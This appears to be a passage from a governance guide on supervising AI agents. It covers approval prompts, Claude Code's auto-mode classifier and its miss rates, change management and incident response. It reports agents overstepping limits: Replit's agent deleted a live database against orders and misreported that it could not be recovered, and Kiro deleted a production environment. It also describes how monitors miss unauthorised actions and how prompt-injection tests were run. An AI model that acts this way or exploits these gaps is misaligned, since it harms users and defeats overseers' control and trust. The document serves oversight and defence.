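No one seems to have independently replicated the tester experiment. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

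Participants in one group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. In a second group, a model allowed some actions itself and referred the rest to participants, who blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive ones. The model had referred all seven excessive actions, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. A deployer whose classifier sends doubtful cases to staff could have the same problem, even if the classifier is perfect.

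A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. This group did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions put to them. An organisation that writes rules for its agents should therefore check how many of those rules only postpone a decision.

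Yan's participants probably caught more than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third contained something to object to. One dangerous command after dozens of routine ones is easier to miss. The two studies also measured different things. In the group that had to review every action, 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport that nobody had requested, though many users might be grateful for it. The simulation took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

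### How an action classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, describes how its classifier works. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a program's code. Each action the agent proposes goes through the following steps:

1. The system compares the action with an allowlist. Tools that can only read or search go ahead at once, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Rules broad enough to allow almost any command don't apply in this mode.
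2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control keeps the earlier text and people can review the change.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and access to outside services, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Here the agent wants to delete the branches on the shared server. The deletion is irreversible, and the engineer may have meant only the copies on her own machine, so the model blocks it.
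5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. It might delete only the local copies, or ask the engineer what she meant.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends.

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 default rules, which cover things such as destroying data, weakening security and changing shared systems. It then assesses whether the user authorised this particular action. An organisation can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts. Anthropic has since added hard refusals, which apply even if the user asks for the action.

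The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, a sensible precaution given how easily agents persuaded the analysts. Leaving out the returned text keeps planted instructions away from the classifier, and a separate scanner checks that text before the agent reads it. With both left out, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job that the agent proposes to cancel.

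### What the error rates mean for a deployer

In March, Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, measured on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. The false negative rate was 17 per cent, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Most actions are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. The table assumes that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The figures for human approval use the catch rate from the tester experiment, which involved different commands, so the comparison is rough.

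| Approver | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 19 | 1 | about 850 |
| **Filter and reasoning stage** | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| **Average tester** | 3 | 17 | not reported |

The reasoning stage prevents about 800 needless blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions. Of the 57 actions that the complete system blocks, only 17 are dangerous, so about seven in ten blocks are false alarms. If only two in 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 96 per cent of blocks would be false alarms. An employee who has to read every block could soon tire of them, just as they would of approval prompts. However, false blocks do little damage to the agent's work, because the agent usually has to retry only once.

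In the earlier example, where each error loses $20,000, a classifier that catches 83 per cent of errors makes each task worth $6.60, if the classifier's own cost is negligible. If it catches 70 per cent, the pessimistic end of the range, each task is worth $4.00. Attentive human review catches 89 per cent, but the reviewer costs $3 a task, so each task is worth $4.80. Automated approval can therefore be the better choice even if it catches somewhat fewer errors.

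Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode had failed to block. In most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Deployers should know whether their staff are using auto mode, since *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan.

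### Tests on harder cases

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on tasks chosen to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the system 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits, such as how much to delete, were not. Of the unauthorised changes that agents attempted, 81 per cent went through, partly because over a third of all changes were of kinds that skip the classifier by design. Among the changes it did check, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

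Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. They also tested an early version, which Anthropic has since strengthened. The result still matters to a company whose staff give vague instructions. If the classifier caught only 19 per cent of errors, the company in the $20,000 example would lose $6.20 per task and would do better not to use the agent. Clearer requests, such as naming the branches to delete, might help more than a better classifier.

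Most automated approvers judge a command by its text, but the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, because its effect depends on the files around it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. With Caper, 6.7 per cent of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. On tasks designed so that the command's text didn't reveal the harm, the figures were 7.8 per cent with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the existing systems.

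One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with another vendor's model as the classifier, so the results don't measure the product as sold. Their own method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. The finance department can't take back an email after sending it to a customer, so its agent would still need approval before sending anything unusual.

Independent tests that Anthropic commissioned gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injection attacks on three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison has doubts about the second result and wants more independent confirmation, although he would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the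 problem (Willison, 2026). The classifier can account for little of the Trajectory Labs result, because Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeed only 0.09 per cent of the time on average with all permission checks off.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were giving up step-by-step approval even before auto mode existed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study, which found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by around their 750th session. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns.

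Anthropic thinks users steadily came to trust the agent and moved from checking each step to intervening when something went wrong. It also acknowledges that, because Claude Code required approval for each action by default, some users may instead have been adjusting the product to suit themselves as they got to know it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reproduced in The Greek Courier).

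The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users supervise more closely. A user who gets a prompt for every action can correct the agent by refusing an action. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to correct it, so interruptions would rise even if people paid no more attention. Also, only people who liked the product enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions.

Monitoring gets harder as agents work for longer. The longest runs nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Few people can watch a log attentively for 45 minutes, and nobody watches an agent that runs overnight. A company that relies on people to interrupt its agents should set up automatic alerts that call someone, and have the agent pause until that person responds.

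### Where to put the checkpoints

IMDA advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, and describes four kinds:

- High-stakes decisions, such as edits to sensitive data or final decisions in medicine and law.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions for which individual users want to be asked, such as purchases above an amount they set.

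Read literally, the second item would require approval for every email. The finance department could reasonably exempt reminders that follow a fixed template and keep approval for anything the agent writes freely.

Adding checkpoints can make an agent less safe if the extra approvals tire the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of people. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and nine of those ten are among the 50 actions with the highest risk scores. A person who reviews only those 50 and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions among them stops about seven. If the same person reviews all 1,000 and their catch rate falls to 13.6 per cent, they stop one or two.

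The content of an approval prompt matters as much as its timing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer little information to base a decision on. IMDA wants requests to be short and to make the risk clear, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the action can be undone. For the finance agent, a useful prompt might read: "Suspend account 2217. Invoice 62 days late; customer disputed it on 4 May. Staff can restore the account, but the customer loses service until then." The dispute date should come from the company's records rather than from the agent, which may have overlooked the dispute.

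Reviewers sometimes need to do more than approve or reject an action. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they accept it, and requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Reviewers should also explain a refusal and make clear whether they object to the method or the goal, because agents typically look for another route after a refusal. For example, if a reviewer blocks an account suspension because the customer should keep access, the agent shouldn't cut off that access some other way.

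X0PA, which sells recruitment software, places its checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, and shows recruiters a matching score with the reasons for each candidate's rank. It trains them to watch for cases the agent tends to misjudge, such as unusual career paths. But recruiters who read only the top of a ranking will miss good candidates whom the agent ranked low, so employers using such a system should also audit a sample of low-ranked applications.

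### Tencent's coding assistant

Tencent applies different approval rules to different actions in CodeBuddy, the coding agent its engineers use. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. Network requests need approval. For outside tools, rules can allow a tool, block it or require the user's approval, and there is an extra check when someone connects a new tool server. Teams can loosen these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

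It seems odd that permission for shell commands lasts longer than permission for edits, since a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands continuously and requiring fresh approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. The protection depends on how well the monitoring works, and IMDA's account doesn't include the monitoring's error rates.

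CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, the explanation says that the command will compress a copy, save it to a named folder and leave the original unchanged. This is much more useful than the command alone. However, the explanation describes the backup as a read-only operation and omits that anyone with access to the folder will be able to read the data. For sensitive systems, a company could add warnings triggered by fixed rules, such as one that appears whenever a command copies customer records.

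### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends that organisations regularly check whether their human oversight still works. It proposes measuring the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and reviewers' response time. A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

Low override rates and short response times can be warning signs, but they don't measure the quality of review. A very good agent would also produce a low override rate. Very short response times are more informative than longer ones, because someone who approves a 60-word request in one second can't have read it. Longer times are weak evidence of good judgement. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each, while those who saw only the actions passed on by the model spent about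 12, yet the second group blocked slightly less of the overreach.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'. This can identify a reviewer who approves everything, but if nearly everyone on the team does that, it will instead identify a reviewer who reads the requests. A manager should therefore look at the cases before deciding who needs retraining.

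A more direct method is to repeat Anthropic's experiment inside the organisation. The finance department could plant test requests, such as a suspension for a customer who has already paid, among the real ones and count how many of the planted requests reviewers stop. The system must never carry out a planted request, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers stop 40 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 66 and 90 per cent, which is precise enough to compare with the minimum rate that makes approval worthwhile. The department should spread the tests across the working day, because a reviewer who catches most errors early on may catch very few after the fiftieth prompt.

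Reviewers also need enough knowledge to disagree with the agent. IMDA gives the example of people who build software by describing it to an agent but can't judge whether the code is robust. More time or a clearer prompt won't help them much, so the organisation should send those approvals to an engineer. If no qualified person is available, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default. The finance agent would then leave an account open overnight rather than suspend it without approval.

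## Keeping policies current as agents change

An organisation assesses an agent once and then runs it for months. In that time the vendor may replace the model, staff may connect new tools, and people may give the agent work that the assessment didn't cover. The agent's tier, test results and approval rules are then out of date.

### When a changed agent counts as a new one

A helpdesk agent can keep its name and login while its owner replaces the model, rewrites the instructions and connects it to payroll. Whether it still counts as the same agent depends on how much of the evidence behind its approval still applies. If most of it does, the agent is a new version of an approved one, and the organisation can limit testing to what the change affects. If not, it is a new agent and needs its own risk assessment and tier.

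An agent should nearly always count as new if it can now change something it could previously only read, or if people outside the organisation can now send it messages. Replacing the model is a harder case, because the agent's permissions still limit it but all the evidence about its judgement comes from the old model. IMDA suggests a full governance review for a new model, but an immediate new risk assessment only for critical changes, meaning those that affect high-stakes decisions.

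When Stability Solutions, a data company in the United States and Singapore, wanted an agent to answer outsiders' questions, it built a separate one because the users were different. The company's 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. The new agent had its own memory, containing only selected data, and employees vetted each outside message before the agent received it. This seems right, but the internal agents select the data, so a person should check what they pass on.

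Small changes can also add up to a new agent. Ten reworded instructions may each pass a light check but together make a cautious agent hasty. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, rather than with the version just before it.

### What can change, and who changes it

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Does the deployer hear of it? | Earlier tests that no longer hold |
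|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | The vendor or the agent's owner | Usually, but automatic moves are easy to miss | All tests of judgement |
| **Prompt** | The owner, or the vendor for instructions built into the product | Not reliably, if the vendor changes it | Tests of whether the agent follows instructions and asks when it should |
| **Tools** | IT staff, suppliers, and users who install extensions | Not always, if tools update automatically | Tests of tool calls, permissions and sequences of actions |
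| **Memory** | The agent as it works, or the vendor for how the product stores it | Rarely | Tests of long tasks and of keeping users' data apart |
| **Connected agents** | Other teams and suppliers | Only if their owners report it | Tests of agents working together |
| **Users** | Managers who widen access, or the vendor | Usually, though the agent's owner may not | Tests of data access and hostile messages |
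| **Task** | Users, a little at a time, or the vendor | Often nobody announces it | The risk score and the tier |

Claude Code and its sister products provide a recent example. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 its default Fable model and switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice to the general name "fable". Individual plans switched immediately, while Team and Enterprise plans switched only when the organisation allowed it. A general name can point to a different model next month, so a deployer that wants its test results to stay valid should specify the full version name.

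Changing the model can also invalidate a prompt's earlier test results, even if nobody has edited the prompt. In Johnson and Naimi's healthcare experiment, the same procedure seemed to help some models and hinder others, so the owner should retest the prompt with each new model.

Vendors also change the instructions built into their products. *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026), from the release-tracking site Tech Dev Notes, reports that the vendor told the agent in a June update to always write tests when it completes a coding task. This is generally good practice, but a team that had approved an agent for small repairs might find it adding files to every change.

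An agent's tools can change without the deployer installing anything. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.331* (2026), plugin sources that administrators have listed centrally update automatically from 30 November unless an administrator turns this off. In the 9 November release, Anthropic also stopped asking users before activating "mods", extensions that the agent writes for itself, in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses checks. Tool calls made by mods no longer trigger an approval prompt, even if the user has set a rule requiring one, but rules that deny an action still apply. Deployers that relied on a prompt to control a dangerous tool, rather than blocking it, may therefore have lost that protection.

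Changes to an agent's memory are less visible. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces its earlier parts with a summary. For many models that can hold a million tokens, it now does this at about 400,000 by default, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026). The summary may reduce a prohibition the user typed at the start to a phrase, or omit it. Tests of long tasks should therefore check whether the agent still obeys its first instruction at the end.

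Anthropic raised the limit on how many messages a coding session in its desktop app can send to the user's other sessions before waiting for the user from 10 to 20. Connections between agents can also become riskier without any update. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on one agent's output, which made an attack on that agent more damaging even though nobody had changed it.

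A vendor can even change the kind of task a product performs. In October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers' ordinary chats could turn into agent work, such as running code or producing files, within the same conversation. A company that lets all staff use the chatbot but only trained staff use agents would have to restore that distinction through the administrator's role settings, because the product no longer makes it.

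### Change management step by step

Change management is how an organisation records, tests and approves changes to an agent and, if necessary, reverses them. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds the report-drafting agents watches for model changes and handles them through the firm's standard procedure, rather than leaving them to users. This is sensible because a user who gets a strange draft can't tell whether the model has changed, and if users updated their own agents, the firm would soon have several versions to test. IMDA doesn't report which tests PwC runs or how many updates have failed them.

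For a helpdesk agent about to get a new model, the procedure might go as follows:

1. The owner records the proposed change in the *agent registry*, the central list of the organisation's agents with their owners, permissions and versions. The entry gives the exact model, the prompt version, the tools, the connected agents and the version to go back to.
2. A reviewer compares the new version with the approved one. The comparison should cover everything, because an update to the model often comes with other changes, such as a new default setting.
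3. Testers run the same policy tests on both versions, including cases in which the agent should refuse, ask for approval or hand over the ticket.
4. A small group of users gets the new version, while everyone else keeps the old one.
5. The owner monitors both groups for differences in errors, handovers and blocked actions.
6. If the new version does worse than a limit set beforehand, the person on call restores the old one.

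The third step needs more repetition than ordinary software testing. If a fixed rule refuses administrators' accounts, a few runs can confirm that it still works. Whether the agent asks for approval when it should is a matter of frequency. Suppose the approved version asks in 198 of 200 test runs and the new one in 190. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally reliable, so the owner should investigate before releasing the new version. (This assumes that the runs are independent. Forty cases run five times each provide less evidence than 200 different cases.)

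An update can improve a safeguard's overall score and still introduce new faults. According to Anthropic, when Apollo Research retested Claude Code's action classifier after an update, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, it would now catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 others. This would be a clear improvement overall, but not for a deployer whose main danger is among the 18. Testers should therefore list the cases that passed before and fail now, even if the total score has gone up.

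Rolling back an agent restores its earlier software but does not undo what the newer version did. The old version inherits the memory that the new one wrote, and tickets the new one wrongly closed stay closed. The old version may also lack recent security fixes. For example, Anthropic says that in Claude Code before version 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode stayed in it even after an administrator had banned that mode. An organisation that rolled back to one of those versions would reintroduce that weakness.

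### GovTech's phased release

GovTech used its phased release to test the agents and develop its controls. Before the release, it tested for common failures and attacks, including invented information and compromised tool servers. It first gave employees two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026.

GovTech had testers attack its controlled route from a sealed environment to approved tools. The first design required developers to set up complicated local environments and run their own infrastructure. GovTech replaced these with the sandboxes built into the coding tools and, where available, a gateway run by the internet company Cloudflare. Developers at GovTech get the revised version first, starting with the design tool Figma, and the rest of the government will follow.

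Users can also choose a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without asking for approval. This replaces a person's check with a technical limit, so GovTech needs to know that the sandbox reliably contains the agent before removing the prompts. IMDA's account gives no error or incident figures for either phase, but it shows why an organisation should not make its first set of controls permanent. Developers have a reason to avoid the approved route if they find it too laborious, and the organisation can only learn how laborious it is once they use it.

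### Behavioural drift

An agent's behaviour can change gradually, or drift, even if nobody has recorded a new version. The agent's memory may have filled with old exceptions, the vendor may have changed something on its servers, or users may be sending different requests. For this reason, IMDA recommends continuing to test agents in live use, but it doesn't specify how much change is too much.

A deployer can work out a limit from its own records. Suppose the helpdesk agent was handing over 20 of 250 tickets a week to an engineer when it was approved. Chance alone would make that number vary between about 12 and 28 in most weeks. If the number falls by one each week, no week looks unusual compared with the one before, but after ten weeks the agent hands over only ten tickets, which is below that range. The deployer can detect the decline by comparing each week with the level at approval.

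Fewer handovers may mean that the agent has become overconfident, or only that staff have had easier problems. To find out, the owner can rerun the original tests twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the agent's current memory. If the results have changed with an empty memory, the model, prompt or tools have changed. If they have changed only with the current memory, the memory is the likely cause, and clearing part of it may be enough. If neither set of results has changed, the work has probably changed, and the tests need new cases.

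### A change of default in Claude Code

A vendor can raise an agent's autonomy without the deployer doing anything, as happened with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that when the mode appeared in March 2026, an administrator had to approve it before anyone on a Team plan could use it. By August, administrators who didn't want the mode had to opt out.

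Anthropic announced on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on that day that the change had taken effect. Administrators of Team plans therefore had a week to choose between three settings:

| Decision | What the administrator does | What staff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept auto mode** | Nothing | Switch to manual approval |
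| **Start in manual mode** | Sets a central default | Switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut |
| **Remove auto mode** | Disables it centrally | Use manual approval, or skip all checks unless the administrator disables that too |

The right choice depended partly on the company's written policy. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, warned that if a company relied on developers approving each action as its control, "that control expires today". Setting a manual default would not have restored it, because any developer could switch back to auto mode. Such a company had to remove auto mode or rewrite the policy. Garner Health had deliberately made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through its central settings.

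Removing auto mode can also reduce supervision. Auto mode ignores the very broad standing rules that nearly half of active command-line users had in June, but Anthropic says they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Administrators should therefore find and delete these rules before removing auto mode, or many commands will run without being checked by a classifier or a person.

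Enterprise customers were due to follow "in the coming month", after notice to their administrators, but the change came later. On 23 September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions still started in manual mode for Enterprise customers and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By 24 November, auto mode was the default on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 of the software (Anthropic). That version came out before 4 November, when Anthropic's changelog mentioned a later one. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, but their staff can switch.

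Anthropic tied the Enterprise change to a version rather than a date, so two engineers in the same company could have had different defaults until both had updated. The administrator's deadline was therefore the first update on any machine. A central setting made in August would have met that deadline without relying on somebody to read an email from the vendor.

Settings need checking after updates. oaoage reports that on Windows, a policy in the system registry now takes priority over Claude Code's central settings file, and that a faulty value there can stop the program from starting. An old registry policy could therefore override a newer ban on auto mode. Updates can also change how unattended jobs run. Before version 2.1.302, some of them could start in auto mode. They now start in manual mode unless someone has specified otherwise, and the software refuses any action that needs approval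 and hasn't received it. This is safer, but a nightly job may stop halfway.

The automated approver has also changed since August. Claude Code now often has Anthropic's servers check an action instead of sending its own request to a classifier. On 6 November, Anthropic removed the fallback to the built-in classifier for some customers that have telemetry turned off, so if the server can't check an action, the software asks the user or refuses the action. The 89 per cent catch rate published in August came from an earlier arrangement, so a deployer that relies on automated approval should test it again.

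### When a vendor retires a model

When a vendor withdraws a model, the deployer can no longer run the version it approved. The deployer has to find, test and release a replacement before the withdrawal date, which the vendor sets.

Deployers may have little time to adapt when a provider removes a feature. On 30 October, Anthropic announced that it would remove the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 November and advised users to move to Opus 5.5. After that date, requests for fast mode return an error instead of running at normal speed. A deployer that needed one week for tests, one week to correct the prompt and two weeks for a limited release would have had three days to spare.

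If the vendor automatically moves requests to a newer model, the problem is harder to notice than an error because the agent keeps working while its test results go out of date. Since June, Claude Code has displayed a warning when it updates the requested model or when that model is nearing withdrawal, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. In unattended runs the warning goes to the error output, where nobody will see it unless the organisation's monitoring collects it.

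Administrators can use enterprise settings to limit staff to a list of models (Anthropic), and from version 2.1.251 a company can attach its own program to block a switch of model or ask for confirmation (Anthropic's *Changelog*). Neither control can keep a withdrawn model available, so the owner should keep the regression tests ready and run them on a likely successor before the vendor announces a withdrawal date. If no successor passes in time, people have to take the work back, so the organisation should know who would do it. IMDA advises deployers to settle each side's obligations with their suppliers, and a contract that also sets a minimum notice period for withdrawing a model would help.

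### Reviews by date and by trigger

Fixed-date reviews are easy to plan but may come too late. With quarterly reviews, a change that arrives at a random time waits about six weeks on average, during which a helpdesk agent with a thousand tickets a month handles about 1,500. Some changes come and go between reviews. On 1 July 2026, Claude Code gained a 60-second timer, after which the agent could continue without an answer to its question (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). The vendor made this optional two days later (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), so a quarterly review at the end of September would have found nothing wrong.

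However, reviewing every change is impractical. Anthropic published changes to Claude Code on seven of the twelve days from 30 October to 10 November, and many were cosmetic. Switching off automatic updates gives the deployer time to pick out the important changes, but it also delays security fixes and, as Alders notes, stops plugin updates.

Triggers let the deployer ignore most changes and respond quickly to the rest. IMDA suggests technical, environmental, performance and regulatory triggers. The following list applies these to the cases above and adds two events that are easy to overlook, the departure of an agent's owner and a vendor's withdrawal date.

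| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone rewords an instruction | Rerun the tests it affects |
| The model changes, or its general name points to a new version | Run all policy tests, then release to a small group |
| The vendor changes which actions need approval | Fix the setting before staff update, and check the written policy |
| A tool is new or gains the power to change data | Review permissions and sequences of actions |
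| The agent gets outside users or a new purpose | Assess it as a new agent |
| Another agent starts to rely on its output | Test the two together |
| Errors or handovers leave the approved range | Restore human approval while somebody investigates |
| A law or contract changes | Check the enforced rules against the new text |
| The owner leaves | Name a new owner or suspend the agent |
| The vendor announces a withdrawal date | Start testing a replacement that week |

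Triggers work only if somebody notices them. One person should read the vendor's release notes for each product, and software should compare the live configuration with the registry every day. A review every three or six months still helps find what both missed, particularly slow changes in the task.

### Finding and retiring unused agents

Agent sprawl is the spread of agents that nobody tracks centrally. If an organisation had 500 agents, each with one named owner, and 12 per cent of the owners left or changed jobs each year, about 60 agents a year would lose their owners. Nobody would then be responsible for reading alerts about those agents or deciding whether they are still needed.

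An organisation can find unapproved agents and agents without a current owner by comparing its agent registry with its staff list, the credentials it has issued and its bills for model use. An agent that has credentials but no registry entry is unapproved, and one whose owner has left needs a new owner. The central identity system that IMDA recommends would prevent many of these cases, because an agent without an entry would have no login. It wouldn't prevent employees from running agents under their own accounts, though the bills may reveal some of those agents.

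An agent whose credentials expire is retired unless someone renews them, whereas permanent credentials stay valid until someone remembers to remove them. The payroll agent at Terminal 3, for example, needs a new credential before each monthly run, so it would lose its authority if everyone forgot about it.

When an organisation retires an agent, the order of the steps matters. The owner first stops new tasks and hands unfinished ones to people, since an agent that loses access halfway through a payment run may leave some suppliers unpaid. The owner then checks which other agents depend on the retiring agent. Next, administrators revoke its credentials, including any it passed to other agents, and delete its scheduled jobs. If it shared a key with another system, they have to replace the key. Finally, a tester tries to log in with the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

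The organisation should keep an agent's logs after retiring the agent, because a customer may dispute a refund months later. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures. The organisation should also never give the agent's identity to another agent, or investigators could confuse the two. But logs may contain personal data, which privacy law may not allow the organisation to keep indefinitely, so it needs to set a retention period. It should also check what the logs contain. A Claude Code update in June added the agent's responses to some customers' existing logs unless they opted out (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*). An organisation that had planned to keep only prompts for several years may now also be keeping customer records that appear in the responses.

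## Incidents and the response to them

Testing and review make failures rarer, but an organisation that runs agents for long enough will have one fail in live use. An *agent incident* is an event in which an agent's action causes or nearly causes harm, or exceeds the agent's authority.

### What counts as an agent incident

If the ticketing system crashes and the helpdesk agent stops working, that is a software fault, because the agent did not cause it. If a thief copies the agent's key and reads staff records with it, that is a security breach, although the agent did nothing. If the agent drafts a wrong answer and an engineer corrects it before anyone acts on it, the draft is only a poor output.

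A crash, a theft of records or a wrong answer can each turn into an agent incident. After a crash, the agent might close 400 unresolved tickets because it can no longer find them. A thief might plant instructions in a ticket to get the agent to fetch the records. The agent might email a wrong answer to every employee.

Blocked attempts are harder to classify. Suppose the agent tries to give itself access to payroll and the access control refuses. Only the control prevented it, so this is an incident of the "nearly causes harm" kind. An organisation can't treat every block this way, though, because some blocked actions are harmless, as 40 of the 57 were in the earlier example of an action classifier. A reviewer should record a near miss if the action would have caused harm without the block. A full response is worthwhile if the agent then looks for a way round the block, or if the same attempt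 keeps recurring. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want operators to prioritise reviewing cases in which a guardrail triggered or a person refused an action.

An authorised action can also be an incident. For example, a finance manager approves a plan to suspend every account that is 60 days overdue, and the agent carries it out exactly, cutting off a hospital whose payment was stuck at the bank. This is an incident because the action caused harm that nobody had accepted. Inconveniencing customers who simply haven't paid doesn't count, because that is the purpose of a suspension. The agent did what it was told, so the remedy is a better plan or a better approval step.

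The definition also covers trivial events. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists "rogue agentic AI" among its types of incident and gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". An incident this minor doesn't need a meeting. The coalition suggests ranking incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers.

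### Two incidents at ordinary deployers

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then reported that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

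Lemkin had put his ban in the prompt as an instruction, and Replit responded mainly with a technical limit. The case also shows why responders shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover.

In the other case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon disputed the account and blamed user error, saying that the engineer's permissions were broader than intended and that any tool could have caused the same outage. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems.

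Both explanations can be true. The outage was an agent incident because the agent's action caused it, and excessive permissions made that action possible. If Amazon had recorded the outage only as human error, it might have retrained one engineer and left other agents with the same permissions.

### Detecting an incident and stopping the agent

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its sequence for handling incidents on SP 800-61 revision 3, the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation prepares for incidents, detects them, responds, recovers and then improves its defences. The same order suits agents, but nearly every step needs additional measures.

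Ordinary detection looks for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unusual country. An agent that goes wrong uses its own login and usual tools, so each log entry may look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline and flagging differences between what it says it will do and what it does. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs.

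Customers and colleagues may notice an incident before monitoring tools detect it, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to have a channel for complaints and vendor alerts. These reports should go to a person, because an agent that handles all helpdesk tickets may close a complaint about itself.

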